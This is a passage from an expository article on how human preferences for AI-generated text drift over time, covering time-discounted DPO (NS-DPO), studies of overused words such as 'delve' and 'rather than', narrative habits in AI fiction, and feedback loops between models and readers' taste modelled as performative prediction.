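$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) + b_t)}}$$

A harsher year then lowers $b_t$ instead of the reward $r$ of the answers people judged that year, and the developers use only $r$ in training. Koren's model of film ratings separated leniency from quality in a similar way. Developers can tell leniency from quality only if people judge some of the same answers in both years, so a company needs frozen references for its training data as well as its benchmarks.

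Cut-offs can also go wrong when the labels are choices between answers. In Meta's process, a model generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and that answer becomes a training example only if its reward exceeds a threshold set in advance. But a reward model's scale has no fixed zero. After retraining, an answer that used to score 2.0 might score 1.5 even if people like it just as much, so an unchanged threshold would be stricter. A team can reset the threshold by scoring a saved set of answers with both the old and the new reward model.

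### When choices are safe to pool

Level drift doesn't change which of two answers people prefer, so developers can pool choices from different years if the ranking has stayed the same. The exception is when stricter judging changes which comparisons end in a choice, as on Arena.

This protection disappears if developers derive the choices from ratings, treating the higher-rated of two answers as the winner. Suppose one story scored 3.5 in a lenient year, and another scored 3.0 after judges had become a point harsher. The first story counts as the winner, although the second is half a point better by either year's standard. Developers should therefore pair only ratings from the same period.

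If the order of preference changes between dates, pooling the choices gives a wrong result even when the choices are genuine. In the ornate stories example, the pooled result of 57% was wrong for both years.

If developers have kept the dates of their preference labels, they can look for a reversal in taste without collecting new ones. Nie and colleagues compare how often surface features, such as emojis or the phrase "I feel like", appear in chosen and rejected answers, to prevent the model from picking up a habit that has little to do with quality. Repeating the comparison for each year would show whether people had stopped rewarding a feature. Suppose the answer with more emojis won 60% of comparisons one year and 45% two years later. Taste may have changed, or people may have been judging different kinds of conversation, so it would be worth showing some of the old pairs to current annotators.

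Preferences from one source can be a poor guide to those from another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a reward model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset correctly predicted 79.3% of that dataset's choices, but only 61.0% of those in Anthropic's older helpfulness data. A model trained on the Anthropic data predicted 72.6% of its own dataset's choices and 67.8% of HelpSteer3's. On each dataset, the model trained on the other one scored about 12 points lower than the model trained on that dataset. The datasets differ in annotators, prompts and answers as well as dates, so changing taste may explain very little of this gap.

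### Adding dates to direct preference optimization

Non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO, is Son and colleagues' method for training on choices whose dates are known. It is ordinary DPO with a weight that falls as a label gets older. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $a$ and a rejected answer $a'$, the difference in reward that ordinary DPO reads from the model's own probabilities is

$$h_\theta(x, a, a') = \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a'|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'|x)}$$

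where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Writing $\sigma(z)$ for $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice is $\sigma(h_\theta)$. Training minimises the sum of $-\log \sigma(h_\theta)$ over all the choices.

Son and colleagues replace the fixed reward $r(x,a)$ with one that depends on the date, $r(x,a,t)$, as in the time-varying Bradley–Terry model. They want the model to satisfy people at the current date $T$, so they need only $r(x,a,T)$. To estimate it, they treat every label as if someone had given it today, but trust older labels less. The best model for today's reward is related to that reward in the same way as in ordinary DPO, and the term that depends only on the prompt again cancels. The new loss is therefore

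$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i, a_i, a_i')\big)$$

where $t_i$ is the date of label $i$. As on a leaderboard that discounts old votes, $\gamma$ is the share of its weight that a label keeps from one period to the next. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label from the latest period has full weight and one from 20 periods earlier has a weight of 0.36.

The weight changes how strongly a label pushes the model, but not the direction. Old choices that people would still make today therefore continue to help, while outdated ones still push the model the wrong way, though less strongly.

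Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly the method can do. They describe people's preferences at time $t$ by a list of $d$ numbers, $\theta^*_t$, and assume that the total movement has a known maximum, called the variation budget:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t \rVert \le B_T$$

Taste may shift a little every month or jump once, as long as the total change stays within $B_T$. The proof also requires some labels from every period and a reference model that gives sufficiently varied answers. It covers a simple class of models in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

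The limit is on regret, the reward the trained model loses compared with the best possible model for today's preferences. For a suitable $\gamma$ and ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most on the order of $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. Quadrupling the drift $B_T$ doubles the limit. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for standard methods when preferences don't change.

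In the proof, the number of labels per period stays within fixed bounds, so more labels mean a longer history. If taste kept moving at a steady pace, $B_T$ would grow in proportion to $n$, and the limit would rise with more data. The guarantee is therefore more useful for taste that changes and then settles than for taste that keeps changing. The method may still work in the second case, but this proof doesn't give much assurance that it will.

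### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested the method on drift they had created, so they knew the right answers. One small artificial test had 100 periods with 20 choices in each. The rule behind the choices stayed the same for 33 periods, gradually changed into a different rule over the next 33, and then stayed the same again. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of new choices correctly with any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. A method that ignored labels older than a cut-off could do about as well, but it learned more slowly and depended more on choosing the right cut-off.

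They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model on three datasets, each with 100 artificial time steps. The first had survey questions about global issues, with labels that gradually moved from American opinion to opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Ordinary DPO predicted about 55% of the final preferences correctly, and NS-DPO more than 60%.

In the second dataset, the labels came from one reward model up to a certain step and from another afterwards. Ordinary DPO did badly when the switch came late and changed the labels of most pairs. If the switch came at step 81 and the two reward models disagreed on 90% of pairs, 72% of the training labels contradicted the current standard. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the labels from after the switch have about 65% of the total weight, despite being only 20% of the data. Ordinary DPO and the weighted method did about equally well when the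 reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, or when there was no switch.

The third dataset moved from a reward for helpfulness to a reward for safety. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO's accuracy was more than 10 points higher than ordinary DPO's. (The printed formula for the gradual change swaps the two rewards, probably by mistake.) Across the second and third datasets, the gaps between the methods were largest, at about 20 points, when the change was large and recent.

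All of these experiments used differences between countries or between reward models to stand in for differences between dates, so none of them recorded people changing their minds. Son and colleagues also made the changes large, for example by keeping only survey answers whose probability differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. For sudden changes in the third dataset, they calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know. A change at step 81 gives about 0.76, and one at step 51 gives about 0.91. But the method worked with a wide range of $\gamma$ values in the artificial test, so knowing the date may not have mattered much.

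The language-model results also measure only how well a model predicts choices between existing answers, not whether people today would prefer what the trained model writes.

Later papers have discussed discounting. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) lists NS-DPO among the improvements to DPO, as a way to deal with drift. A stronger test would use real choices made over several years, training on the earlier ones and trying to predict the later ones. It would also have to establish how many of the differences between years were changes in preference.

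### Changed minds and inconsistent answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked the same people the same questions on several dates. The results show how hard it is to recognise a change of preference in a record of choices. They can't show how fast taste changes, because the questions were about morality.

Participants saw two hypothetical patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. The description of each patient gave eight facts, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and the time spent on the waiting list. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, over as much as two weeks. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a different order. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention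 checks.

When people were given the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other.

That doesn't mean up to a fifth of their preferences changed, because a person with a constant 90% chance of choosing patient A would still depart from her usual answer about 10% of the time. Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement declined as the time between sessions grew, but the rank correlation was only −0.12, so time alone explains very little of the disagreement. The models would disagree somewhat even if nobody's preferences changed, because 60 choices are too few to estimate the importance of eight facts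 precisely.

The results for different groups don't settle the question either. For 55 people, the individual answers were unstable but the fitted models were fairly stable, which looks as if they answered inconsistently without changing their principles. For another 153, both were unstable. The importance these people gave to each fact appeared to shift more and more over the sessions, but the measure adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise, even for someone who answers at random. More stable participants came to rely on fewer facts, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

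Unstable answers made the participants harder to predict. Networks trained on individual people's choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. For a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. Part of this difference is unavoidable. If someone departs from her usual answer to a comparison 20% of the time, even a perfect model of her preferences will be wrong that often.

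Errors that grow with time are better evidence that preferences changed. For the least stable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session became less accurate on later questions. Models trained on the second session showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant. If participants had been equally inconsistent throughout the study, the models would have been equally inaccurate throughout, though participants may also have answered more carelessly as the study went on.

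If answers differ only by chance, developers should average as many as they can, whatever their age, but if preferences have changed, they should give recent answers more weight. Discounting older answers when the differences are random wastes data. With equal numbers of labels in each of 100 periods and $\gamma = 0.95$, the weighted labels are only about as informative as 39 periods of unweighted ones, so random error is about 1.6 times as large as it would be without discounting.

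### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy for outdated preferences is to collect new ones. For every version of its character model, Meta collected new annotations and rebuilt the set of high-scoring training examples from the latest user conversations. The new labels also covered the kinds of answers the current model gave, which an old dataset can't do. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, but the reports of success don't cover the quality of the writing.

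This is also the most expensive remedy, and it doesn't remove every old preference. Meta's developers kept mixing in preference data from Llama 3.1, the model they had started with, partly to keep up scores on general benchmarks. They also changed the questions they asked annotators as new problems appeared. A difference between two years' labels could therefore come from changes in the questions as well as changes in people's taste.

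A small set of new labels may also provide little evidence about less common requests. If only 1% of a company's prompts ask for poems, 5,000 new choices will include about 50 on poetry. Old choices may still be the best evidence for such requests, even if they are somewhat outdated.

### Choosing a discount

Discounting takes almost no extra work if the labels have dates, but someone has to choose $\gamma$. Research on films provides a rough example of a slow rate. *Streaming Recommender Systems* (2016) measured how quickly its estimates of people's tastes stopped resembling earlier estimates. The correlation fell by half in 3.12 years for users and in 13.06 years for films. A weight that halves every 3.12 years corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.98 per month. If preferences in clothing lost half their relevance in 14 months, $\gamma$ would be about 0.95 per month. Neither value has been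 shown to be the best one for training a language model.

Discounting may not help. It didn't improve Koren's predictions of film ratings, and he told Communications of the ACM that it lost too much useful information. By contrast, *Time-aware Collaborative Filtering with the Piecewise Decay Function* (2010) found that a carefully shaped discount clearly improved a different kind of recommendation system. Developers therefore need to test discounting on their own data. They can set aside the latest month of choices, train on the rest with several values of $\gamma$, including 1 (no discount), and keep the value that best predicts that month.

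The best value may change over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) cites a method that estimates a model's current error from new and historical data, using time windows whose length adapts. A similar method for preferences could use a long history while taste is stable and a short one after a sudden change.

A change in judges can look like a change in taste, as it can with votes on a leaderboard. If a company hires American judges for four years and German judges in the fifth, NS-DPO will move the model toward German preferences, even if opinion in both countries has stayed the same. This is a mistake if the company only changed the firm that supplies its judges.

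### Re-labelling a fixed sample

Before discounting or replacing old labels, a company can find out how many have changed by saving 1,000 pairs and showing them to its current annotators every year. It should also have two comparable groups of annotators judge the pairs a week apart, to measure how often labels differ when taste has had no time to change.

Suppose new verdicts differ from the originals on 15% of pairs after a week and on 25% after two years. The extra 10 points suggest that preferences have changed. With 1,000 pairs in each comparison, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The annual check requires 1,000 new judgements, compared with 100,000 to relabel a dataset of 100,000 pairs. If most of the extra reversals concern ornate stories, the company can relabel only the pairs that contain them.

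The sample consists of old answers, so it can't show what people think of styles that didn't exist when the company saved them. A thousand pairs may also include too few of any one type to detect a change in that type. With only 50 pairs of a type, the same comparison would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

### Asking for the taste of a given date

If each label comes with its date, a reward model can also learn from all the labels without merging them. With the year as an input, it could learn that people chose the ornate stories 75% of the time in 2023 and 30% in 2025. Developers could then use it to train a language model to match either year's preferences.

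Son and colleagues tried simply adding the time step to each prompt and using ordinary DPO. This did little better than leaving the time out. One possible reason is that the test was set at step 101, a number that did not appear in training, and nothing in the prompt showed that step 101 resembled step 100 more than step 1. A named year or group might work better, because a language model has already learned something about how Americans or Germans answer surveys, but this experiment doesn't test that.

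Another option is to show a reward model examples of recent choices instead of a date. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a set of reward models chosen in advance has difficulty following changing preferences. It proposes a reward model that adapts to examples in its input without further training. The paper also uses response times, which can help indicate how strong a preference is because people tend to decide faster when one option seems clearly better. It shows theoretically that, with response times, this approach can recover people's preferences correctly. The method would still need current examples, and old datasets that recorded only the chosen answer would lack response times.

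Recording the date of a preference label takes almost no effort when the label is collected, but recovering it later may be impossible. Companies should also record which group each annotator belongs to, because an apparent change in taste between years may otherwise reflect a change of annotation supplier. Even a complete record covers only the dates on which people were asked. A reward model can predict next year's taste by continuing a trend, but detecting a reversal, such as a return to ornate prose, requires new labels.

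## When models change the tastes they are judged by

New labels show what people prefer now, but the people who supply them have already read a lot of text by earlier AI models. If that reading has changed their taste, the labels measure a standard that those models helped to create.

Suppose raters slightly prefer stories that end with a quiet image, such as an empty chair. Training amplifies this preference until most AI stories end this way. Readers then tire of these endings or come to see them as a sign of machine writing, much as habituation and distinction end other fashions, so later raters mark them down.

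Each step of this loop needs its own evidence. Most of the evidence so far concerns single words and phrases, because they are easy to count.

### What raters reward

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether people prefer text that contains the words language models overuse. To find those words, they had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One had only learned to continue text, and the other had also received later training, including on human preferences. The second used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the first and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often, though the first produced "nuanced" only once or twice.

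Juzek and Ward then made 30 pairs of abstracts, each with one version full of the overused words and one with few. They left out texts with any of the 21 most notorious AI words. They recruited participants from African and Asian countries because companies often hire their raters in the Global South. In 4,039 choices, participants picked the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

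The experiment is only weak evidence of a small preference. Chance would rarely produce its result if every choice were independent, but some people and some pairs lean one way. A model that allows for this gives the 52.4% a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts an even split within the margin of error. Juzek and Ward report that estimate as highly significant, but they tested it against zero rather than the 50% expected from raters with no preference.

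The result also depended on the word. Participants chose the richer version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", and 54.5% of the time in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this difference only afterwards, so it needs to be replicated. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), suggested that evaluators may also treat "delve" differently from other overused words. Some raters may already have recognised both words as typical of AI.

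Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, examined four large collections of recorded choices and found a clearer preference for the phrase "rather than". Among answers of equal length, the phrase raised the odds of being chosen by 37% in one set of human choices and 24% in another, so an answer with an even chance would win about 58% or 55% of the time. In the two sets of choices made by language models, the phrase raised the odds by 9% in one and made no difference in the other. Answers that contain the phrase may also be better in other ways, such as drawing distinctions more carefully.

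To isolate the effect of the phrase "rather than", Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from research papers and replaced each "rather than" clause with one of the same length that made no contrast. Four open reward models scored the original sentence higher in 67% to 71% of cases. Because each sentence had only one replacement, the test can't show whether the higher scores came from the contrast or from the clause's other content.

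Model-written fiction has been criticized, but there is little measurement of it. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten describes a post by the blogger nostalgebraist about stories by R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The post complains about "eyeball kicks", flashy images that impress a reader at first glance. In examples from R1 and an experimental OpenAI model, a jar of laughter shatters and pools on the floorboards, and a woman finds her shadow coiled under the kitchen table. Such an image may work well on its own but is tiresome when there is one every few sentences. The newsletter suggests that raters with little training rewarded these images. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because neither company has shown what its raters preferred in fiction.

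### From a slight preference to a habit

Even a preference too small for raters to notice could have a large effect. In the ideal solution to the training problem, with the penalty setting that Son and colleagues use ($\tau = 0.1$), training multiplies the reference model's odds of using a device by the tenth power of the odds that raters prefer it. If the reference model uses the device in half of its answers and raters prefer answers with it 52.4% of the time, the trained model will use it 72% of the time. If raters prefer them 58% of the time, the trained model will use the device about 96% of the time. Developers usually stop training before the model reaches this solution.

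It is harder to show that preference training has multiplied the use of a device. The comparison of the two Llama versions is consistent with such an effect, but the versions also differ in other training. Zamaraeva and colleagues studied the training stages separately using Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose makers published a copy from each stage. Each copy wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For papers from 2026, the model used "rather than" 0.44 times per thousand words after learning to imitate example answers, 0.22 times after preference training, and 0.21 times at the end of training. For papers from 2019, the rates were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.04. The uses were few and the model is small, but these results don't suggest that preference training multiplied the use of the phrase.

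On the same kind of task, the commercial model GPT-6-sol used the phrase about twice per thousand words, compared with 0.13 times in human papers from 2019. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect the companies' preference data and training goals explain the difference. Outsiders can't check this, because the companies don't publish that data.

A model can also have habits in how it builds a story. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories. Five models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and OpenAI, then wrote stories of about 5,000 words from these prompts. One of the five, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme. The AI stories differed from the human ones in consistent ways.

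| Narrative choice | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Emotion shown through bodily sensation | 38% | 81% |
| Imagery based on smell | 57% | 82% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| References to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |

A classifier given only such narrative choices separated human from AI stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2%. This score counts both missed cases and false alarms and gives the two groups equal weight. Russell and colleagues also had a model edit clichés and overblown prose out of 278 of the AI stories. This lowered the score only from 95.5% to 93.9%, so the differences were not just a matter of wording.

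The five models also made similar choices to one another. When Russell and colleagues ranked all the stories by how unusual their combinations of choices were, 24.7% of the human stories fell in the rarest tenth, compared with 7.1% of the AI stories.

These comparisons don't show that raters caused the difference, because the study included no model from before preference training. The models also worked from a short premise that someone else had written, which may have led them to write tidy plots with a single storyline. The human stories were probably more varied partly because they came from anthologies with many authors, while each model wrote about 10,000 of the AI stories. Whatever the cause, anyone who reads a lot of AI fiction will keep seeing the same few choices, even if they switch between companies' models.

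### What a reader sees and a rater doesn't

Votes on pairs of short answers can't measure how much repeating a stylistic device bothers readers, because a rater may see the device only once, while a reader may see it eight times in one document and again in the next.

Zamaraeva and colleagues counted uses of "rather than" in papers on language technology. The phrase appeared in 36% of 4,744 papers from 2019 and 94% of 1,821 papers from 2026, and the average number of uses per paper rose from 0.65 to 8. Two annotators then read 1,000 uses in context without knowing which papers they came from. One found 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying. For the other, the figures were 0% and 8.3%.

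One use in twelve may seem harmless. But if each use has an 8% chance of annoying a reader, the chance that a paper with eight uses contains at least one annoying one is

$$1 - 0.92^8 \approx 0.49$$

Allowing for the different numbers of uses in real papers, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% of the 2026 papers contain at least one use that would annoy the first annotator, and 42% contain at least one that would annoy the second.

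Both annotators co-wrote the study and expected the newer uses to annoy them more. They couldn't favour either year directly because they didn't know the source of each use, but the expectation may have made them more alert to the phrase. The first annotator marked 91 uses as annoying and the second marked 66, but they agreed on only 19.

In the annoying uses, the writer tended to praise one alternative and disparage the other, often by rejecting something that few researchers would defend. By the first annotator's labels, the annoying clauses also added more to a sentence's score than the acceptable ones did for three of the four reward models. The second annotator's labels showed no such pattern. Training on the rewards from those three models would therefore favour the uses that at least one reader found annoying.

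The annotators made all their judgments in 2026, so those judgments can't show that anyone's taste had changed. The phrase's newer uses differ from its older ones, and readers in 2019 might have disliked the newer uses just as much.

### Words that fell after they became notorious

Words that people learned to associate with chatbots provide evidence of change over time. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in almost 1.3 million abstracts that researchers posted to a preprint server between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" became much more common after ChatGPT appeared, then started to decline in April 2024. That March and April, other researchers had published lists of words that suggested AI writing. "Significant", another word that ChatGPT favoured, kept becoming more common, and it is too ordinary to make anyone suspect an author of using AI.

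Another group had attributed the decline of "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have taken effect later, and that authors probably reacted to the bad publicity. The timing supports them, but the two explanations differ by only a month or so. Later declines can't show which explanation is right, because newer models have since dropped the word as well. In *SlopBench*, the typical model used it no more often than people do.

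An author who deletes "delve" may still like the word but not want to sound like a chatbot. The word's decline in writing shows that authors are avoiding it, but readers may enjoy it as much as before.

One stylistic device can become less common while a similar one becomes more common. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6-sol revise its papers based on 2026 titles, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per thousand words, but phrases of the form "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. The model rarely swapped one for the other within a sentence, but their combined rate hardly changed, so the revisions would not have helped a reader tired of being told what a claim is not.

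### Speech moves both ways

Spontaneous speech is better evidence than writing that people have absorbed a chatbot's vocabulary, because a chatbot may have supplied the words in a written text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), a study later extended to April 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classified as unscripted conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they estimated how often people would have used it without ChatGPT by combining the usage histories of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour.

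In podcasts about science and technology, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% margin: 22% to 63%). It peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the estimate. In a sample of podcasts on all subjects, it rose by only about 9%, then fell to 35% below the estimate (margin: 7% to 57% below).

After chatbots stopped repeating "delve", its use fell below normal, which suggests that speakers began to avoid it. If people had used the word only because chatbots repeated it, its use should have just returned to normal. The estimate of this drop becomes less certain as the years pass. The fall in the general sample was also much larger than the rise, so many of the people who dropped the word had probably never picked it up from a chatbot.

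Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more frequent in speech, though the increase was statistically credible for only 13.

Yakura and colleagues also tested a chatbot's direct effect on word choice in an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with an AI partner that was secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the AI. They used the partner's word in 58% of descriptions and the alternative in 23%. When they later chose the better label, they picked the partner's word 63% of the time. Because the synonyms were assigned at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference.

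Only 15 participants noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment took place in one session, so the effect may have faded within hours. But the experiment shows that exposure can make people like a word more, which is the opposite of what the loop predicts. Whether they come to like a word more or less may depend on whether they notice that it comes from a machine.

### Blind tests and guesses about authorship

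If readers react against machine writing once they recognise it, blind comparisons of human and AI writing measure both how good a text is and whether the reader suspects a machine. *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, in Max Read's newsletter, describes a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which people correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a poem only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. The participants evidently noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion. Porter and Machery suggest that they mistook the complexity of the human poems for machine incoherence.

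Read argues that many blind preferences are guesses about authorship, because people want to prefer human writing and so favour whichever text sounds human to them. If so, a *New York Times* quiz that asked readers which of two passages read better measured their beliefs about AI style. The labelling experiment with poems supports the claim that people want to prefer human writing, since they rated the same works higher when they believed poets had written them. But readers may simply find the AI text clearer. Showing the same pairs to two groups, and asking one which passage they prefer and the other which they think a person wrote, would show how closely preferences match guesses about authorship.

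In 2026, Zamaraeva and colleagues ran a small blind test in which two doctoral students rated how likely 303 passages from research papers were to be machine-written. Some passages were by people and some by GPT models. Neither student could tell the GPT passages from human ones from 2019 better than chance, but both were more suspicious of passages that contained "rather than". Given a random passage with the phrase and a random one without it, the first student had a 65% chance of rating the one with the phrase as more suspicious, and the second had a 62% chance.

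They made the same mistake with human writing from 2019, treating the phrase as a sign of AI even in papers that predated chatbots. One student thought 41% of the passages with the phrase were probably by a machine, compared with 21% of those without it. For the other student, the figures were 24% and 11%.

AI text can also lose the signs that make it recognisable as AI. Russell and colleagues cite *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, in which training models to imitate human style cut the share of creative texts flagged as AI from 97% to 3%. Readers preferred the results to the work of expert writers. This fits Read's argument, because the text no longer sounded like a chatbot, but the training may also have made the writing better.

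Expertise probably matters as well. In the studies that Marco and colleagues compared, ordinary readers often preferred AI fiction while experts preferred human work. This could be because experts had read more and so recognised stock devices sooner. If so, ordinary readers may come to agree with the experts as they read more AI fiction. If the two groups instead want different things from a story, more exposure won't make their preferences more alike.

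In 2026, several literary prizes came under suspicion over the use of AI. The Algorithmic Bridge, an opinion newsletter that sides with the accusers, reports that Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector, flagged four winning stories from the 2025 and 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prizes and none from the previous thirteen years. The writers denied using AI. After a month of examining drafts and notes, the Commonwealth Foundation concluded that AI had not written the stories, but it kept its evidence confidential. The organisers of another prize are investigating a winning story, which the author's agency maintains is the author's own work. In a third case, a publisher stopped working with a novelist after traces of AI appeared in the metadata of some documents. The novelist denies the accusation.

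The clean record for earlier years is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of those stories date from before ChatGPT, so they can't show how the detector handles writers who have since read a lot of AI prose and absorbed some of its habits. (Pangram also gave computing credits to Russell and colleagues' project.)

If the accusations are true, experienced judges preferred machine writing when they didn't suspect it, and if not, readers are now holding a style against the people who write in it. Either way, prize results would be a problem as gold labels for a benchmark, because many readers changed their verdict on these stories though the text hadn't changed.

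### Performative prediction and stable points

Perdomo and colleagues formalized such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes what it predicts. For instance, if an app sends every driver down the road it predicts will be fastest, that road becomes slow.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that people produce after its release. A company that retrains on the latest data moves from one model to the next by

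$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}\big(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)\big)$$

Retraining picks the model with the smallest average error on the data that the old model's release produced. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data its own release produces. For a writing model, a stable point would be a style that raters reward just as much after everyone has got used to it.

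*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the condition under which repeated retraining is certain to reach a single stable point. It involves three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. The other two describe the error function, with $\gamma$ for its minimum curvature and $\beta$ for how quickly its slope can change. Retraining settles if

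$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

In other words, people must not react too strongly to each new model. If they do, retraining may still settle, but nothing guarantees it.

A toy model shows what can happen. Let $s$ be the share of texts that contain some device, such as the empty chair. Raters like the device when it is rare, are indifferent when it appears in half of all texts, and dislike it beyond that, so their liking is $1 - 2s$. Training sets the next share in proportion to this liking, with a strength $c$:

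$$s_{t+1} = c\,(1 - 2s_t)$$

The share stays the same from one round to the next when $s = c/(1+2c)$, which is about 0.22 for $c = 0.4$. Each round of training multiplies the share's distance from this value by $-2c$, so the share alternates between being above and below it. These swings shrink if $c$ is below 0.5, but if $c$ is above 0.5 they grow until the share reaches its minimum of zero. The table starts from a share of 10%.

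| Round | $c = 0.4$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 40% | 48% |
| 2 | 14% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 28% | 40% | 57% |
| 4 | 17% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 26% | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | 19% | 10% | 0% |

With $c = 0.6$, the device ends up in 60% of texts in one round and none in the next, indefinitely. If the company chooses the share by minimising squared error, $\gamma/\beta$ equals 1 and the sensitivity is $2c$, so the general theorem's condition is also $c < 0.5$.

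Pooling votes from different dates blurs real changes of taste, but it would also dampen the swings in this loop. If each round of training used the average of the last two rounds' votes, the share would settle for any $c$ below 1. At $c = 0.6$, it would approach 27% instead of swinging between extremes. A company that trains only on the newest labels may therefore follow taste more closely but also cause more of the swings in taste.

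A stable point can be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining reliably leads to a single stable point that is the worst possible model for the data it produces. The toy model gives a milder example. If readers' total enjoyment is the device's share multiplied by their liking for it, $s(1-2s)$, it is greatest when the device appears in 25% of texts. With $c = 0.1$, the share settles at about 8%, where readers get only 56% of the maximum enjoyment. Retraining would never correct this, because each round fits the votes it receives.

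The use of "delve" in speech rose and then fell below its old level, which looks like the first swing of such a loop. We can't tell from one swing whether the next will be smaller or larger. Real taste also doesn't have to follow a straight line, and a notorious word may never become popular again.

### Reversal or lock-in

Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed a different outcome, the lock-in hypothesis. It holds that models learn from people who have learned from models, and that opinions stop changing as models and people confirm each other's views. Applied to taste, it implies that readers would come to like a stylistic device because they see it everywhere, and would then reward the next model for using it.

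Changing a minus sign to a plus in the toy model gives a crude version of this:

$$s_{t+1} = c\,(1 + 2s_t)$$

If $c = 0.4$ and the share starts at 10%, it rises to 48%, then 78%, then 100%, where it stays. With a weaker response, the device doesn't take over completely. At $c = 0.2$, for instance, the share settles at 33%.

The picture-guessing experiment supports lock-in, because people took up a word after a few minutes with a chatbot that used it, while the fall of "delve" supports reversal. Both could happen, but to different features of writing. People reacted against "delve" after newspapers and social media had made it famous, whereas almost nobody in the experiment noticed the chatbot's synonyms. If the difference depends on whether people notice, "significant" and "meticulous" could stay common because few people think of them as AI words. The narrative choices in *StoryScope* are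 even harder to notice than words, so readers may come to expect stories to explain their themes and not connect this with AI.

One way that could help decide between the reversal and lock-in hypotheses for a particular device is to save pairs of texts that differ only in whether they contain it, and have new readers judge the pairs every year. Reversal predicts that the version with the device will win less often after the device becomes common. Lock-in predicts that it will win as often or more often, and that readers will disagree with one another less.

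The second test is whether people keep using a word in speech after models stop using it. Under lock-in, its use should stay high, while under reversal it should fall to its old level or below. The use of "delve" has followed the pattern expected under reversal. The words that have stayed common haven't yet been tested this way, unless the models people use have also dropped them.

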